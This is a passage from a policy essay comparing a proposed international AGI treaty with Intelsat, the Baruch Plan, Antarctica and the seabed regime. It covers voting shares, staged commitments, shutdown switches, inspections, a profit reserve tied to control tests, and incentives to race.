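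Both sides had good reasons to accept two stages. The Americans wanted a quick success in the space race and needed other countries to provide ground stations and agree on radio frequencies. They cared most about early choices, such as what type of satellite to build. The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so Europe could accept a small vote in 1964 and count on better terms later. The Americans tried to make the interim period last as long as possible, but when it ended, they accepted the smaller vote they had expected.

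Forethought proposes a similar body for AGI. In its draft treaty, the United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. Countries that don't join but refrain from training the most advanced models would get 10%, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23% in stages. The treaty would be interim, and members would have to make permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

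The voting rules could give the United States more power than they appear to. Major decisions require two-thirds of the votes, and votes follow shares, except that companies' shares carry no vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5% of the votes, and could take major decisions alone. If companies' shares did carry votes, it would need the support of almost every share held by the other founders, or help from elsewhere. Forethought's summary of the proposal also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders, which would prevent the United States from deciding alone, but the draft treaty omits that condition.

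The American lead in satellites was expected to fade, whereas a lead in AI might grow. Forethought recognises that a country whose dominance is increasing may be less willing to promise away future influence. It also points out that the United States depends on allies more in AI than it did in satellites, because Taiwan makes the most advanced chips and the Netherlands makes the machines that produce them. Those allies can use these supplies to bargain, at least until American factories can replace them.

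A satellite system could also share its technology fairly safely. A commenter on the forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubted that a project with many members could stop the technology from spreading, and thought this alone might be enough to reject such a project. Forethought's answer is to have few founders and give later members less access. This should reduce the number of places the technology could be stolen from, though nine governments are still harder to secure than one.

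### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the United States' plan for atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage everything that could easily lead to a bomb, including uranium mines and large plants, and would license safer activities. The plan drew on an earlier American report, which proposed spreading the plants among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, others would have plants too, and the seizure would warn them to prepare. Forethought's draft treaty would place half of the data centres outside the United States for a similar reason.

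The Baruch Plan settled ownership immediately but transferred power in stages. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its existing ones only after the controls were working and states had agreed on punishments, which no country could veto. A few days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and then discuss how to enforce the ban.

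Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own programme while the Americans still had bombs and could delay the next stage. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have had to give up their bombs, about nine at the time, without being able to check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. At the end of December the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan needed Soviet agreement and never got it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

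Stalin had already ordered an urgent effort to build a bomb, so he may not have accepted any plan that stopped it, however its stages were arranged. The Americans also made their promises less convincing by testing two bombs in the Pacific in July, and in August Congress cut off atomic cooperation even with Britain, America's partner in the Quebec Agreement.

Smaller steps might have made the bargain less risky, but the arsenal was too small to divide usefully into stages. Giving up one of nine bombs would hardly have reduced the threat to a Soviet city, and even the last bomb would still have been frightening. Trained AI models are similarly hard to divide, because a government either has a working copy or doesn't. Chips are easier, because one side could place another thousand under joint guard each time the other opened a data centre to inspectors.

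### Time, inequality and visibility

| Case | How soon people could use the resource | How unequal the parties were | Whether others could see a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctica | Minerals were decades away, if they were worth mining at all | Seven countries had claims, but neither superpower was among them | Yes; inspectors could go anywhere, and a mine would be hard to hide |
| Seabed | People expected mining soon, but it still hasn't started | A few countries had the technology, and many others had the votes | Mostly; ships are visible, though damage on the ocean floor isn't |
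| Intelsat | Within a year of signing | The United States was far ahead, but everyone expected its lead to shrink | Yes; members used the same system and could watch launches |
| Baruch Plan | One country already had bombs | One country had a monopoly, and its main rival was determined to end it | Only with inspectors inside a very secretive country |
| Advanced AI | Companies already sell it | A few developers and two states lead, and the gap could widen quickly | Partly; large data centres are visible, but what runs in them isn't |

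A freeze seems to work best when there is nothing to take yet. The Antarctic claimants lost no income by waiting, but AI companies already earn billions, so a complete freeze on their income would cost somebody money immediately. It also wouldn't be enough for the resource to be far off. People thought seabed mining was close in 1982, and it would have been hard to hide, yet the regime lost important members because its voting rules gave too much power to countries that couldn't mine.

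Intelsat suggests that an unequal bargain over something immediately useful can still work. But the United States, which led it, wanted partners for prestige and access, and a slow satellite programme didn't threaten any member's survival. Conditions were much worse for the Baruch Plan in 1946, because the atomic bomb was ready, only the United States had it, and neither the Americans nor the Soviets could check on the other. An AI agreement could resemble either case. Of those three conditions, the lack of inspection is probably the easiest to improve.

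These comparisons can't prove much. With four cases and three conditions, almost any explanation will fit, and the states involved also differed in how much they trusted one another.

### What an AI coalition could settle now

A staged settlement for AI could start with the rights that nobody can safely postpone. Members would accept security rules, outside tests and inspections from the first day. They would name the people who can order an emergency halt and guarantee one another emergency access, for instance to a vaccine design during an epidemic or a repair for a flaw the system found in a power grid. The agreement should state that a halt takes priority over access, so that nobody can use an access right to block a halt.

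The penguin dispute suggests that safety rules shouldn't require unanimity. A coalition of nine could let any three members order a 30-day pause and require seven to lift a standing rule. This would sometimes stop a safe system for a month, but members could tighten the rules quickly after an accident and couldn't loosen them just because of one bad quarter.

The order of the duties also matters, given what happened to the Baruch Plan in 1946. If the leading member doesn't have to hand over its keys until everyone else has admitted inspectors, the others will suspect that it never will. Instead, inspectors could enter all the members' data centres on the same day the leader gives its partners working shutdown switches.

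Income could then be split into two parts. If a joint project cost $300 billion to build and made a profit of $200 billion a year for ten years, its funders could receive 30% of the profit during those years, or $60 billion a year. This return of about 15% a year might be enough to attract them. The other 70% would go into a reserve, which would hold $1.4 trillion after ten years, before interest. A cap of $100 billion a year on the funders' share would keep it from becoming enormous if profits rose tenfold.

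The members would leave most of the reserve undivided, but they could guarantee each founder and the rest of the world a small part from the start. In the earlier example of two great powers, a promise of a tenth provided most of the benefit of insurance. Such a promise is also easier to enforce than a promise of half.

The reserve would open only after the project passed tests of control that the members had set at the start. Outside testers could judge the system's behaviour and its defences against theft, but the members would have to show that their courts and governments accept the coalition's authority.

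Withholding the money could discourage members from rushing. Suppose one member will get a quarter of the $1.4 trillion, or $350 billion. Skipping some safety work would let it earn $20 billion sooner but lower the chance of passing the tests from 90% to 80%. That would reduce its expected share by $35 billion, so it does better to do the work. Without the reserve, it would gain $20 billion by skipping the work.

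That calculation depends on an honest test. If testers will pass the system even if the work isn't done, the member loses nothing by skipping it. Every member will want the reserve to open, so they may all prefer lenient testers. That is worse than the conflict between Microsoft and OpenAI over declaring AGI, where at least one side wanted a strict test. The coalition could pay testers the same whatever they found, publish their results, and release the reserve over several years so it could stop payments if a fault appeared. If the project hadn't passed by a fixed date, the money could go to purposes that benefit no member in particular, such as disaster relief.

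A new joint project could adopt these terms more easily than an existing company. Anthropic's shareholders, for example, already own claims with no end date. A government that forced most of the company's profit into a reserve would probably have to compensate those shareholders.

### Racing for the next negotiation

Forethought raises a serious objection to any deal with an end date. If one party is stronger when the talks begin, it will get better terms, and the weaker party will lose the insurance it wanted. Knowing this, both sides may race to be strongest when the deal expires, and the deal might collapse even before then. In the draft treaty, the permanent talks could take place up to five years after AGI, when the leading member might need its partners least.

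The reserve can make this worse. If a year of hurried work gave one member another ten percentage points of the $1.4 trillion, that member would gain $140 billion, more than the funders of the whole project receive in two years. Opening the reserve in five equal parts wouldn't help much, because a member that got ahead and stayed ahead would gain $28 billion each time, the same $140 billion in total.

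The members could reduce the gain from taking the lead by fixing a formula for most of the reserve at the start. If they allocated three-quarters of it by population or in equal parts, a lead of ten points would bring only $35 billion. They could also agree that no single review may move a member's share by more than two points, which would reduce the gain at each review to $7 billion. But they would then benefit less from waiting, because they could change less in light of what they learned. A formula that ignored the leader's contribution might also keep the leader out, as the 1982 Convention kept out the United States.

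Another reply is to keep the old terms in force until the members agree on new ones, as Intelsat's founders and the Antarctic Treaty's signatories did. On Forethought's figures, a power whose chance of winning everything has risen to 95% no longer wants an even split. Under this rule, it would still be entitled to only half until its partner agreed to a change, so a bigger lead would bring no legal advantage. But members who like the old terms can refuse every change, however unfair those terms have become, and the rule fails if the stronger power can leave.

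The coalition could also copy Article IV and agree that nothing a member builds during the interim period counts towards its share. Members might measure each other's computing power on the day they sign and use those figures in all later talks. Freezing claims this way is easier for land than for AI, because building more research stations doesn't let a country sell Antarctica, whereas a country that builds a more powerful model can sell the model's services or use it to threaten its partners, whatever the agreed figures are.

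It would be safer to stop members from getting far ahead. Forethought's draft treaty would limit their ability to build up their own strength by requiring permission to train large models outside the joint project. The leaders of all nine founding states would have access to shutdown switches. Each state would also hold part of the encrypted model, and six would have to agree to unlock it, so any four could keep it locked. These safeguards would have to work even against the member hosting half the data centres, and no one has tested them in a real dispute. Members could also still collect chips, hire researchers and plan a separate project for when the treaty ended.

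How much the members should leave for later therefore depends on how they expect the leader's advantage to change. If they expect it to shrink, as Intelsat's founders did, they can leave the shares open and review them every few years. If they think one member may gain a decisive advantage before the next review, they should fix everyone's minimum share and distribute the keys before the project starts, while the future leader still needs the others' money and chips.
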